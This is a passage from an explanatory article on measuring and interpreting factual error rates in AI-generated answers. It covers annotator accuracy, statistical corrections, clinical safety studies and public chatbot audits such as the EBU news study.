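The researchers checked some of the results by hand. The change had invalidated 92% of 64 responses to difficult prompts, such as programming and maths questions, but only 59% of 32 pieces of creative writing. Counting harmless changes as faults makes an annotator's sensitivity look lower than it is. If only 59 of 100 planted faults are real, an annotator who catches 70% of real faults and ignores harmless changes will mark about 41 of the 100. Researchers who didn't check their planted faults would conclude that the annotator misses most faults.

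Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested model judges instead of people, using pairs of revised responses in which only one version had fixed the planted fault. When a strong model had written the revisions, the judge preferred the corrected version in only 54.6% of pairs. Replacing human annotators with a model judge therefore doesn't guarantee fewer missed faults.

### Do AI suggestions help?

AI programs can also suggest marks for people to accept or reject. In the study by Krishna and colleagues, these suggestions helped people find more of the planted faults.

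*JuICE* (2026) gives an idea of how much unaided annotators can miss. It collects cultural and language errors in 1,050 chatbot responses. For example, one story set in Indonesia treats the scent of jasmine as a sign of peace, but Indonesian readers tend to associate it with death and spirits. Two native speakers and two language models marked each response separately. People then reviewed the marks, and the researchers kept an error only if every reviewer accepted it.

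People had marked an average of 2.26 errors per response, but the final collection has 7.1. Even if 2.26 is the average for one person and the two people never marked the same error, they found at most 4.5 per response. The models therefore found at least 2.6 errors per response that neither person had marked. In a later test, however, none of ten models found more than 48% of the errors that people had marked.

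Reviewers accepted between 84% and 93% of the models' marks, depending on the model, country and language, but only 64% to 87% of the other person's. The models may have marked clearer errors, since more of their marks concerned plain language mistakes and wrong facts. Or reviewers may have trusted the models' explanations too readily. Giving reviewers some deliberately wrong suggestions would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

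Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured this kind of overreliance directly. They built an AI checker that searches the web, quotes evidence, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. On 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini, the checker agreed with careful human labels 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for ordinary raters working alone. They then showed different groups of raters different parts of the checker's output for the 280 sentences on which it was least confident.

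Showing raters only the evidence (search results and quotations) worked best. These raters judged 79.3% of sentences correctly when the checker's verdict was right, against 71.3% for unaided raters, and did about as well as unaided raters when it was wrong (64.0% and 61.5%). Raters who also saw the checker's reasoning and verdicts reached 86% when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. So an AI's suggestions can help annotators detect faults but can also anchor them to its mistakes, even though these raters had been warned that the checker might be wrong.

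*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found a similar difference when people judged AI answers about documents. People who saw a model's explanation accepted the AI's answers more often than people who had only the document. People who saw relevant passages accepted the answers less often and tended to reject too many. This suggests that explanations lead annotators to miss faults, while passages alone may lead them to mark some correct statements as faulty.

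Assistance can also stop helping as raters gain experience. When Jain and colleagues tested more experienced raters from the same pool, unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped with difficult sentences, and showing the checker's full output, with verdicts and confidence scores, made raters less accurate. A sensible approach is to have annotators mark the text alone first, then show them evidence or suggestions and record what they change. This keeps the independent marks and shows how much the suggestions contributed.

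### Correcting the rate

If researchers know the annotators' sensitivity and specificity, they can correct the fault rate. The marks include real faults that annotators caught and sound statements that they marked by mistake. If *p* is the true fault rate, then

observed rate = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*).

Solving for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

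*p* = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With 70% sensitivity and 98% specificity, an observed rate of 10% becomes (0.10 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.08 ÷ 0.68, or 11.8%. But an observed rate of 3% becomes 0.01 ÷ 0.68, or 1.5%. The correction raises one rate and halves the other. The reason is clearer in the counts for 1,000 claims:

| | Observed rate 10% | Observed rate 3% |
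| --- | --- | --- |
| Real faults | 118 | 15 |
| Real faults that annotators mark | 82 | 10 |
| Sound claims that annotators mark | 18 | 20 |
| All marks | 100 | 30 |

When faults are rare, nearly all claims are sound. These annotators wrongly mark 2% of sound claims, so they raise about 20 false alarms per 1,000 claims however few real faults there are. In the last column, two thirds of the marks are wrong. The observed rate is too high whenever the true rate is below 6.25% and too low whenever it is above. False alarms matter more as models improve, because they make up a larger share of the marks as the fault rate falls.

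*LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) rechecked 108 marks that crowd workers had made on text written from structured data, and judged only 45.3% of them fully correct, even though the workers had passed a qualification test. The crowd workers in the hotel study by Schmidtová and colleagues did about as badly.

The correction is also sensitive to the specificity figure when faults are rare. An observed rate of 3% becomes 2.9% with 99% specificity, 1.5% with 98% and zero with 97%. In a test on 100 sound statements, annotators with 98% specificity would raise two false alarms on average, but could easily raise one or three by chance, which would change the corrected rate to 2.9% or zero. Measuring specificity precisely enough to tell these values apart takes many hundreds of sound statements. If the observed rate is below 2%, the formula with 98% specificity gives a negative number, which means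 that either the specificity figure is too low for this text or the sample had unusually few marks.

Reporting a range is therefore better. If sensitivity is between 60% and 80% and specificity is between 97% and 99%, an observed fault rate of 10% corresponds to a true rate between 9% and 15%, and an observed rate of 3% corresponds to a true rate between zero and 3.4%.

Even a range assumes that annotators do as well on the new text as they did on the test. That assumption failed in the study by Hosking and colleagues. If false alarms are ignored, the crowd workers caught about 21% of the faulty responses written in the ordinary style (4.3 ÷ 20.3). Applying that sensitivity to the other styles would raise the crowd's rate from 2.2% to about 10% for assertive responses and from 7.1% to about 34% for cautious ones. The researchers themselves found 24.6% for assertive responses and 12.5% for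 cautious ones. The corrected rates still put the two styles in the wrong order, and the cautious rate is much further from the researchers' figure than it was before the correction. To compare two models, researchers should therefore measure sensitivity and specificity separately on each model's text.

### Estimating what both annotators missed

When nobody has tested the annotators, researchers can use two independent sets of marks to estimate how many faults both missed. The method, capture–recapture, comes from ecology. To estimate the size of a fish population, ecologists catch and tag some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch has tags.

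Suppose annotator A marks 12 faults in a response, annotator B marks 10, and 8 are the same. A found 8 of B's 10, or 80%. If A also found 80% of all the faults, there are 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15 in total. In general,

estimated total = A's marks × B's marks ÷ marks in common = 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15.

Together they marked 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different faults, so the estimate is that both missed one.

This assumes that B is no more likely to find a fault that A found than one that A missed. Usually B is more likely to, because some faults are obvious and others are hard for everyone. Suppose a response has 10 easy faults and 10 hard ones, and each annotator finds an easy fault with probability 0.9 and a hard one with probability 0.2. On average, each marks 11 faults and they have 8.5 in common, so the estimate is 11 × 11 ÷ 8.5, or about 14, when the true total is 20. Both annotators miss 6.5 faults on average,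 but the estimate implies that they miss fewer than one. If nobody can spot a certain kind of fault, such as a plausible but invented statistic, faults of that kind don't affect the estimate.

False alarms have the opposite effect. In the first example, A marked 4 faults that B didn't, and B marked 2 that A didn't. If 2 of A's extra marks and 1 of B's are false alarms, the real counts are 10 and 9, with 8 in common. Removing the false alarms lowers the estimate from 15 to about 11, the number of real faults they found between them. Researchers should therefore have someone check the marks, especially those that only one annotator made, before they use the formula.

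The estimate can also be too high if the annotators notice different kinds of fault. A language model and a native speaker might work well together for this reason, as in *JuICE*, but their marks would overlap little, so the number of missed faults would be overestimated. If both annotators have seen the same AI suggestions, their marks will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Only marks made before the annotators see any suggestions, or each other's work, are suitable for this calculation.

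## What does the faulty share say about the quality of one answer?

Suppose annotators check every claim in a response, miss nothing, and find that 10% are faulty. The response is 90% reliable in the narrow sense that a claim picked from it at random has a 90% chance of being sound. But readers usually have a particular question, and a few claims matter to them far more than the rest.

### Wrong conclusions and harmless dates

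The fault rate doesn't give the chance that the main conclusion is wrong. Suppose a model writes 100 responses, each with nine supporting claims and one main conclusion, and each response has exactly one fault. The fault rate is 10%. If every fault is in a supporting claim, all 100 conclusions could still be right. If every fault is in a conclusion, all 100 are wrong. (In a derivation, one false early step may be enough to undermine the conclusion.)

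The fault rate doesn't measure harm either. A response about a medicine might make 20 claims and have one fault, a dose ten times too high. Its fault rate is 5%, but a patient who follows it could die. A cathedral history with five wrong dates among its 20 claims has a fault rate of 25%, but the errors would do most visitors no harm.

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) measured how little the usual score changes when the key fact is wrong. GPT-4o wrote paragraph-long answers to 6,733 questions. It then made two altered copies of each answer, one that left out the most important information and one that made it false. For example, the false copy of an answer about Geronimo's tribe begins by calling him a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache.

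The researchers scored all three versions with an automatic form of FActScore. They also had GPT-4o label each claim as vital, okay or less important for answering the question. For questions with a single right answer, the results were:

| Version | All claims: share unsupported | Vital claims: share unsupported | Answers with an unsupported vital claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 17% | 27% | 45% |
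| Key fact removed | 17% | 28% | 42% |
| Key fact falsified | 23% | 51% | 90% |

Making the key fact false raised the ordinary fault rate by only six percentage points. Removing the fact did not change the rate, since a missing fact leaves no claim to check. The measures based on vital claims changed much more when the key fact was false. But 45% of the original answers had an unsupported vital claim, so either many of them were already wrong or GPT-4o marked many sound claims as unsupported.

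### Padding

The lighthouse response from the earlier example has 3 false claims among 20, a fault rate of 15%. Adding 20 true but trivial claims, such as that the lighthouse is a building, that it has a lamp and that ships pass it, would lower the rate to 3/40, or 7.5%. The reader would have more to read, and the same three mistakes would remain. With enough padding, a writer could bring the rate as close to zero as they like.

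In a cruder example from *Core* (2024), a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. *Core* proposes counting only claims that are informative and don't repeat each other, so someone has to decide which claims are informative.

Answers can be padded unintentionally. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on legal questions, the experts' reference answers averaged 536 words and Claude Sonnet 4.6's about 2,320. Much of the models' extra length was background and step-by-step treatment of undisputed points. This material is probably easier to get right than the disputed point, so it would tend to lower an answer's fault rate even when the answer gets the disputed point wrong. The benchmark avoids this problem by separating answers that fail on a central point from those that fail only on lesser ones.

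### Weights, grades, counts and coverage

Other measures can limit the effect of padding, but each requires a further judgement. Suppose a sailor asked about the lighthouse. Five of the original 20 claims matter for navigation, including the false one about the range of the lamp, so each of them gets a weight of 3. The other 15 get a weight of 1 and the trivial claims get 0. Then

weighted fault rate = total weight of the faulty claims ÷ total weight of all claims = (3 + 1 + 1) ÷ (5 × 3 + 15 × 1) = 5/30, or 17%.

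Suppose also that a good answer would cover ten key facts, and this one gets eight of them right.

| Measure | Before padding | After padding | What someone has to decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fault rate | 15% | 7.5% | What counts as one claim |
| Weighted fault rate | 17% | 17% | How much each claim matters |
| Number of serious faults | 1 | 1 | How much harm each fault could do |
| Number of faults | 3 | 3 | What counts as one fault |
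| Share of key facts covered | 80% | 80% | What the answer should contain |

Importance weights work only if the padding gets little or no weight. If each trivial claim had a weight of 1, the weighted rate would fall to 5/50, or 10%. The weights also depend on the reader, since a historian might care more about the opening date than about the lamp. Wanner and colleagues admit that it isn't clear where the weights should come from, especially for open-ended requests. In a biography, there is no agreed reason to rank someone's occupation above their birthplace. *MAD-Fact* (2025) bases its weights on how many strong models' answers include a claim. This method is convenient, but it would give a low weight to a crucial warning that most models leave out.

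Severity grades depend on what could happen if someone relied on the faulty statement. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial questions, scores responses out of 100. It deducts 3 points for a minor factual error, 12 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, such as an error that reverses the main conclusion. A critical error also caps the score at 60. The cap is sensible because it stops many correct details from outweighing a critical error, but the choice of 60 rather than 40 or 20 is fairly arbitrary.

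The simplest remedy is to count the faults, but a count makes long responses look bad. Three faults in a 200-claim report are a much better result than three in a 20-claim note, although the editor has three corrections to make in either case.

Coverage measures also take account of what a response leaves out. The F1@K measure described earlier does this by setting a target number of supported claims. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, object that the right number depends on the question and the level of detail the user wants. They instead collect documents about the question and extract a list of reference facts. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and its importance to the topic, and these ratings determine its weight. Then

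weighted recall = total weight of the facts covered ÷ total weight of all the reference facts.

This measure depends on which documents the search finds. The reference lists averaged only about 7 to 11 facts per question, so a good answer based on other sources could score badly.

Measuring coverage and support together shows what extra text achieves. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote 8.1 claims per reference fact and GPT-4o mini wrote 5.2. Gemini covered only slightly more of the facts than GPT-4o mini (44.4% against 42.6%), and the documents supported a smaller share of its claims (28.6% against 38.6%).

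### Do longer answers have more faults?

Padding an answer with trivial statements lowers its fault rate, but asking a model for a longer answer can raise it. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, GPT-4o wrote biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. Only the requested length varied, from about 100 to 500 words. An automatic checker searched Wikipedia for support for each claim and then, if necessary, Google. In a separate test on 786 claims, the checker agreed with the majority verdict of human judges 89% of the time.

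The share of unsupported claims in the biographies rose from 5.5% at 100 words to 9.5% at about 500. For the other subjects, it rose from 1.9% to 3.1%. These increases are small, but the number of faults in an answer rises much more. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, a 500-word biography has about 8.6 times as many unsupported claims as a 100-word one (5 × 9.5 ÷ 5.5).

The researchers used the biographies to test three explanations. The first was that early errors cause later ones. An unsupported claim made the next claim slightly more likely to be unsupported (a correlation of about 0.1), but had no significant effect on the claims after that. They also changed facts in the first sentence, such as a date of birth, and had GPT-4o continue from there. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the biography was 8.8% after a falsified opening and 9.2% after the original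 one.

The second explanation was that a model becomes less accurate as the preceding text gets longer. In the test, GPT-4o wrote a section of varying length on someone's early or personal life, followed by a 200-word section on their career. The length of the first section made almost no difference to the accuracy of the second.

The third explanation, that the model runs out of facts it knows well, fits the results best. The share of unsupported claims was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher when GPT-4o wrote 400 words on a single topic, such as someone's career, than when it divided the 400 words between two topics. For example, GPT-4o's 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru says that he became Chief Justice of a state high court in 2010, but the 200-word version wrongly gives the year as 2009.

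All of this evidence comes from one 2024 model, and newer work suggests early errors sometimes matter more. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, collected 111 answers in which one of three models had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. They replaced the wrong fact with the right one and had the model continue. Two annotators, who didn't know which version they were reading, marked the later claims. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

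However, replacing the wrong fact with a different wrong fact worked about as well. When asked the question separately, the models gave the right answer in only 2 of the 111 cases, so they probably didn't know enough to continue correctly. The researchers had also chosen answers in which the model had built on its mistake, so some of the later errors might have disappeared in any fresh attempt. The experiment is good evidence that the first fact affects what follows, but not that correcting it is what helps.

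Faults can also be concentrated near the end of a response, as Min and colleagues found with biographies. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) divided long summaries into fifths and used a program to score how well the source document supported each part. For the longest documents, scores for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.76 in the first fifth to 0.61 in the last. Most other models had a similar pattern, but Mistral 7B often did not. Scores for human-written summaries dipped in the middle and recovered towards the end, so a late decline isn't inevitable in summaries.

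An editor who checks only the opening paragraphs could therefore judge a long response too favourably. A short answer's low fault rate may also be partly due to its length. In a small test in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), concise answers seemed better supported than longer ones, but after an adjustment for length the longer ones seemed better supported.

### Faults and omissions in clinical notes

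Medicine has some of the best evidence on how serious faults are, because clinicians can judge how a fault might affect the patient. Few studies include such judgements, however. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review in which only one of 30 studies analysed the risks to patients.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, recruited 50 doctors to check 450 clinical notes sentence by sentence. The notes came from 18 experiments, mostly with different prompts and procedures for GPT-4, and each experiment covered 25 consultations. Two doctors compared each note with the consultation's transcript. They marked note sentences that the transcript didn't support as hallucinations, and clinically relevant transcript sentences missing from the note as omissions. A senior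 clinician settled their disagreements. A fault was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences examined | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences marked | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Marked sentences judged major | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Major faults per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

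Hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major, but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. A reader who saw only the 1.47% hallucination rate would therefore miss most of the serious problems. Major hallucinations were also more common than that figure suggests, averaging about one for every five notes.

The omission rate of 3.45% is also hard to interpret, because the denominator includes every sentence of the conversation. Greetings and small talk don't belong in a clinical note, so the notes must have left out a higher share of the relevant sentences.

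The 1.47% combines experiments with very different results, so it doesn't describe any particular system. In one unsuccessful experiment, GPT-4 extracted a list of facts before writing the notes, and the notes had 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total. The best experiments had only a few. GPT-4 is an old model. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product used some of the prompts.

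### NOHARM

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) studied medical advice instead of notes. They first posted the study in December 2025 and have since revised it with newer models. It uses 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists. For each case, the researchers listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249 in all. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 (clearly inappropriate, with severe potential harm) to 9 (clearly appropriate, with severe potential harm if left out). An action counted as severe only if all three agreed. A program then matched each AI system's advice to the list, and its matches agreed with physicians' about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

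Advice from the 20 main language models and four specialised medical tools had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. For comparison, the researchers scored a plan of doing nothing, which had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than the advice from any of the systems. A blank answer would amount to the same plan, but an annotator would find no false statements in it.

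A wrong decision can make an answer's reasonable details much less useful. In one case, a patient with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to the cancer drug nivolumab but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next infusion and referring the patient urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended going ahead, with preventive medicines, a slower infusion and frequent checks of vital signs. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's answer as the weaker one. Its precautions may be sensible if the infusion goes ahead, but they matter much less if the patient shouldn't have it.

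These percentages don't predict how many patients would come to harm, because they are based on a doctor following the advice as if it were complete. The program also often counted an action as omitted when the advice implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange anyway.

Wu and colleagues also calculate an overall score, in which mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24. They chose these weights because small changes to them hardly altered the ranking of the models. This is a good reason to trust the ranking, but it doesn't mean that one severe error does as much harm as 24 mild ones. The ranking also barely changed when they penalised long answers.

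*IatroBench* (2026) likewise scores harm from omissions separately from harm caused by what a response recommends or states. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omissions and only 0.09 for recommendations and statements. A model judge gave these scores, but like the NOHARM results, they suggest that medical advice can be nearly free of harmful statements and still leave out something the patient needs.

### When the fault rate is useful

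The fault rate is useful for telling a mostly sound answer from a mostly wrong one. If one answer to a question has 5% faulty claims and another has 60%, the first is almost certainly the better starting point, provided its claims aren't mostly padding and it gets the main point right. Small differences mean much less. In a 20-claim answer, the difference between 5% and 10% is a single claim, which careful annotators could easily disagree about.

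The marks on individual statements are often more useful than the percentage marked faulty, because an editor can use them to see what to change. The percentage can help the editor decide whether the answer is worth editing. If 3 of 20 claims are false and the main point is sound, the errors are easy to correct, but if 12 are false, it is probably quicker to start again.

The fault rate can also track revisions, especially when there is a fixed text to check them against. In *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), language models rewrote doctors' replies to patients to make them more empathetic. When the original reply was under 200 characters, the rewrite contained on average 1.45 to 1.9 times as many facts as the original, depending on the model. The share of well-grounded facts in Mistral's rewrites was 65% for these short replies and 88% for long ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's share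 was between 90% and 95% for all lengths. The percentage works well here because the models were meant to change the tone without adding facts.

Asgari and colleagues similarly tested different prompts on the same consultations. In one series of experiments, hallucinations fell only from 4 to 3, so the fault rate hardly changed. Major omissions fell from 61 to zero, but this improvement was visible only because the doctors had also checked for missing information.

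Such comparisons are fair only if annotators split and mark both versions by the same rules. They should also report the number of claims and faults next to the percentage, since a revision can improve a response and still raise its fault rate. Cutting the 20 trivial claims from the padded lighthouse response doubles its rate from 7.5% to 15%, even though the response still has three faults and now has half as many claims to check.

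## Can fault percentages be compared across models, studies and years?

Suppose annotators find faults in 10% of one model's claims and 13% of another's. The second model may be less accurate, but the difference could also come from harder prompts, stricter annotators or chance variation in the sample.

### How much could be chance?

Suppose the 10% comes from 100 responses with 20 claims each. If all *n* claims were independent, the 95% margin of error would be

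1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 2,000) = 0.013,

or 1.3 percentage points. The model's long-run fault rate on prompts of this kind would then probably be between 8.7% and 11.3%.

But faults tend to cluster, so a second false claim in the same response tells researchers less than a false claim in a new one. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures this. It is 0 if claims from the same response are no more alike than claims from different responses, and 1 if every response is either entirely sound or entirely faulty. With *m* claims per response, clustering multiplies the variance by the *design effect*:

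design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ.

If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The margin of error is multiplied by the square root of this, about 2.2, so it becomes ±2.9 points. The 2,000 claims give only as much precision as about 417 independent ones.

Checking more claims in the same responses therefore helps much less than checking more responses:

| Responses | Claims checked in each | Claims checked in total | Margin of error |
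| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | ±2.9 points |
| 100 | 40 | 4,000 | ±2.8 points |
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | ±2.0 points |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | ±1.8 points |

In the last row, annotators pick five claims at random from each response. They check no more claims than in the first row and get a much smaller margin, but they have to read four times as many responses.

The 0.2 is only an example, and researchers should estimate the correlation from their own marks. They can also use the bootstrap, which doesn't need the formula. A computer draws 100 responses at random from the 100 in the sample, allowing repeats, and calculates the fault rate. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results gives the range. It must draw whole responses, because drawing single claims would again treat the claims as independent.

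### The same prompts and hidden names

The difference between two models' fault rates has a larger margin of error than either rate alone, because chance affects both. If the 10% and the 13% each come from 100 responses to different prompts, with the same clustering, the margin on the difference is about ±4.3 points, so the 3-point gap could easily be due to chance.

Giving both models the same prompts usually shrinks the margin. Suppose that two models each answer the same 100 prompts and annotators judge whether each response has a fault:

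| | B's response is faulty | B's response is sound | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's response is faulty | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| A's response is sound | 2 | 68 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

If the 30% and the 20% came from different prompts, the margin on the 10-point difference would be ±12 points, so chance could explain it. If both models answered the same prompts, researchers can set aside the 86 prompts on which the models did equally well or badly. A did worse on 12 of the other 14. The margin falls to about ±7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

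Using the same prompts also prevents one model from getting easier questions than another, a problem that a larger sample can't fix. ChatGPT's biographies were much less accurate for obscure people, so the same model could have different fault rates on two samples with different shares of famous people.

Annotators also shouldn't know which model wrote a response, because they may be more lenient on borderline claims from a model they expect to be better. Even with the names hidden, they may recognise a model by the usual length or layout of its responses. Each annotator should mark a random mix of both models' responses, so that the annotator's strictness affects both models equally.

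### Public audits

Journalists, charities and companies have published several large tests of chatbots. The best documented is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, carried out with the BBC. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged 2,709 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found a "significant issue" in 45%.

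In a test by Saturn, a British company that supplies AI to financial advisers, 17 current models failed 57% of the time (reported in Randall, 2026, *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*). In a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, 14% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated (reported in NPR, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and described the results as mixed (*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*).

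| Audit | Questions | What counts as a failure | Date of the test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EBU | 30 common questions about the news | Any issue that could materially mislead the reader, or no direct link to a source | May–June 2025 | 45% |
| Randall, on Saturn | 121 questions about money, five times each | Any required figure, rule, warning or deadline missing | 2026 | 57% |
| NPR | How to vote | Wrong or outdated information | October 2026 | 14% |
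| Full Fact | 22 factual and civic questions, repeated daily | Separate standards for accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility | 2026 | Mixed |

The first three percentages are shares of whole answers, so they shouldn't be compared with shares of claims. They also can't be compared with each other. The gap between Saturn's 57% on money and NPR's 14% on voting doesn't show that chatbots know more about voting.

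### How strict is the standard?

In the EBU's own data, the fault rate depends heavily on which issues count. Journalists rated each answer for accuracy, sourcing, context, added opinion, and whether it separated opinion from fact. They found at least a minor issue in 81% of answers, a significant issue in 45%, and a significant accuracy issue in 20%.

The standard also changes which assistant looks worst:

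| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant issue with sourcing | Significant factual inaccuracy, leaving out quotations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini had by far the most answers with a significant issue but the fewest with a significant factual inaccuracy. Most of its failures concerned sources, such as naming a broadcaster without linking to anything. When inaccurate quotations are counted too, between 18% and 22% of each assistant's answers had a significant inaccuracy. Without Gemini, the overall share of answers with a significant issue would have been about 34% instead of 45%. The 45% is not the share of answers that were false, though sourcing still matters because readers need sources to check an answer.

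Some of the inaccuracies were errors of reasoning. In one example from the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide to the faults the journalists found, Perplexity noted that a Georgian broadcaster's website had no information about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. It concluded that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not. The journalists counted a mistake like this under the same heading as a wrong date.

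Saturn's rule is stricter in another way, because an answer passes only if it contains every item on a list. If a question requires eight pieces of information and a model supplies each one 90% of the time, independently, it will supply all eight only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). That happens to be the average pass rate in Saturn's test.

Many of Saturn's failures were omissions. Missing figures, limits or deadlines accounted for 18.4% of failures and answers incomplete in some other way for 37.1%, which together make up about 32% of all answers. Made-up rules accounted for 6.1% of failures, or roughly 3.5% of all answers. Leaving a deadline out of an answer about pensions can cost someone money, but the headline "wrong financial answers most of the time" suggests that the chatbots mostly stated falsehoods.

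Other reports use labels that are harder to interpret. Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, reports that a fifth of the answers in one test were "highly problematic". The EBU's figure for significant inaccuracy is also a fifth, but what a doctor means by "highly problematic" may be quite different from what a journalist means by "could materially mislead".

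### Which questions, and how many?

The difficulty of the questions can matter more than the choice of model. Excluding sourcing problems, the EBU found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. Saturn's models failed 46% of the easiest questions and 88% of the hard ones. A test with more hard questions would have given the same models a higher average failure rate.

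The EBU's questions came from real audience searches, and the researchers did not select them for difficulty. For an August analysis, by contrast, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, and several models repeated misinformation. But in Full Fact's benchmark, no model repeated the core misinformation around the sensitive civic questions. Both Full Fact results can be right, because a chatbot may handle a question about voter ID well and still treat a convincing fake photograph as real.

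Voting questions also produced very different figures in the same month. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reports on a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides in which the highest error rate was 48%. NPR's 14%, by contrast, is an average over seven chatbots. A guide to a whole ballot also has many more places for a mistake than an answer about a polling station's opening hours.

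Asking each question repeatedly is useful because a single answer may be unusually good or bad. But repeated answers are clustered, just like claims in the same response. A model that answers the same 22 questions on each of 70 days produces 1,540 answers. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 69 × 0.8 = 56.2, so the 1,540 answers provide about as much information as 27 independent ones. Full Fact's daily repeats are a good way to find out whether a chatbot's answers change, but they don't replace asking more questions.

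The same caution applies to Saturn's best performer, Claude Opus 5, which failed 39% of the time. The margin of error for its 605 answers would be ±3.9 points if the answers were independent, and ±8.7 points if the five answers to each question always passed or failed together. The real margin is presumably in between.

### Who marks the answers?

The EBU hid the assistants' names from its 271 journalists, who reviewed about eleven answers each. It also gave them written and video instructions, with examples of minor and significant issues to show the difference. Even so, the share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across the 23 sets (one broadcaster marked sets in two languages).

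Each set had only about 120 answers, so even if every set had the same true rate of 45%, chance would usually spread the results from about 36% to 54%. The actual range is more than twice as wide. The assistants may be worse in some languages or find fewer sources from some broadcasters, but some newsrooms may also have marked more strictly. The EBU acknowledges all these possibilities and warns that it didn't design the study to compare countries.

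Because fault rates vary between newsrooms, the 45% is also less certain than a sample of 2,709 answers would normally make it. If the answers were independent, the margin would be about ±2 points. But with a range this wide, the newsrooms' rates probably have a standard deviation of roughly 10 points, so a different group of 23 newsrooms could easily have averaged about 4 points higher or lower.

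Project teams then checked that the journalist had evidence for every significant issue. This check removes false alarms but won't find faults that the journalist missed, so it can only lower the rate.

The organisations also have a stake in the results. Broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences and want control over how AI companies use their work, and Saturn sells AI to the advisers whom people might consult instead of a chatbot. These organisations chose the questions and standards, so although their figures may be accurate, independent marking of the same answers would be useful.

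### Which version of the chatbot?

A chatbot's name doesn't identify which version was tested. In Saturn's test, free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. The EBU used free versions with their default settings, because most people probably use those. That was reasonable for studying the public's experience, but the results are weak evidence of how well the best models available at the time performed.

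Fault rates can also depend on how testers access a model. In the test that NPR reported, about one in three of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with one in ten of ChatGPT's. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got similar results on the web interface.

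If so, the interface probably doesn't explain much of the gap. The objection is still serious in general, because ordinary voters use the website or the app, and a model reached through a developer interface may lack the instructions or search tools that the company adds to those products. Testers can settle such disputes by asking the same questions through both interfaces on the same days and publishing both fault rates.

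### Changes from year to year

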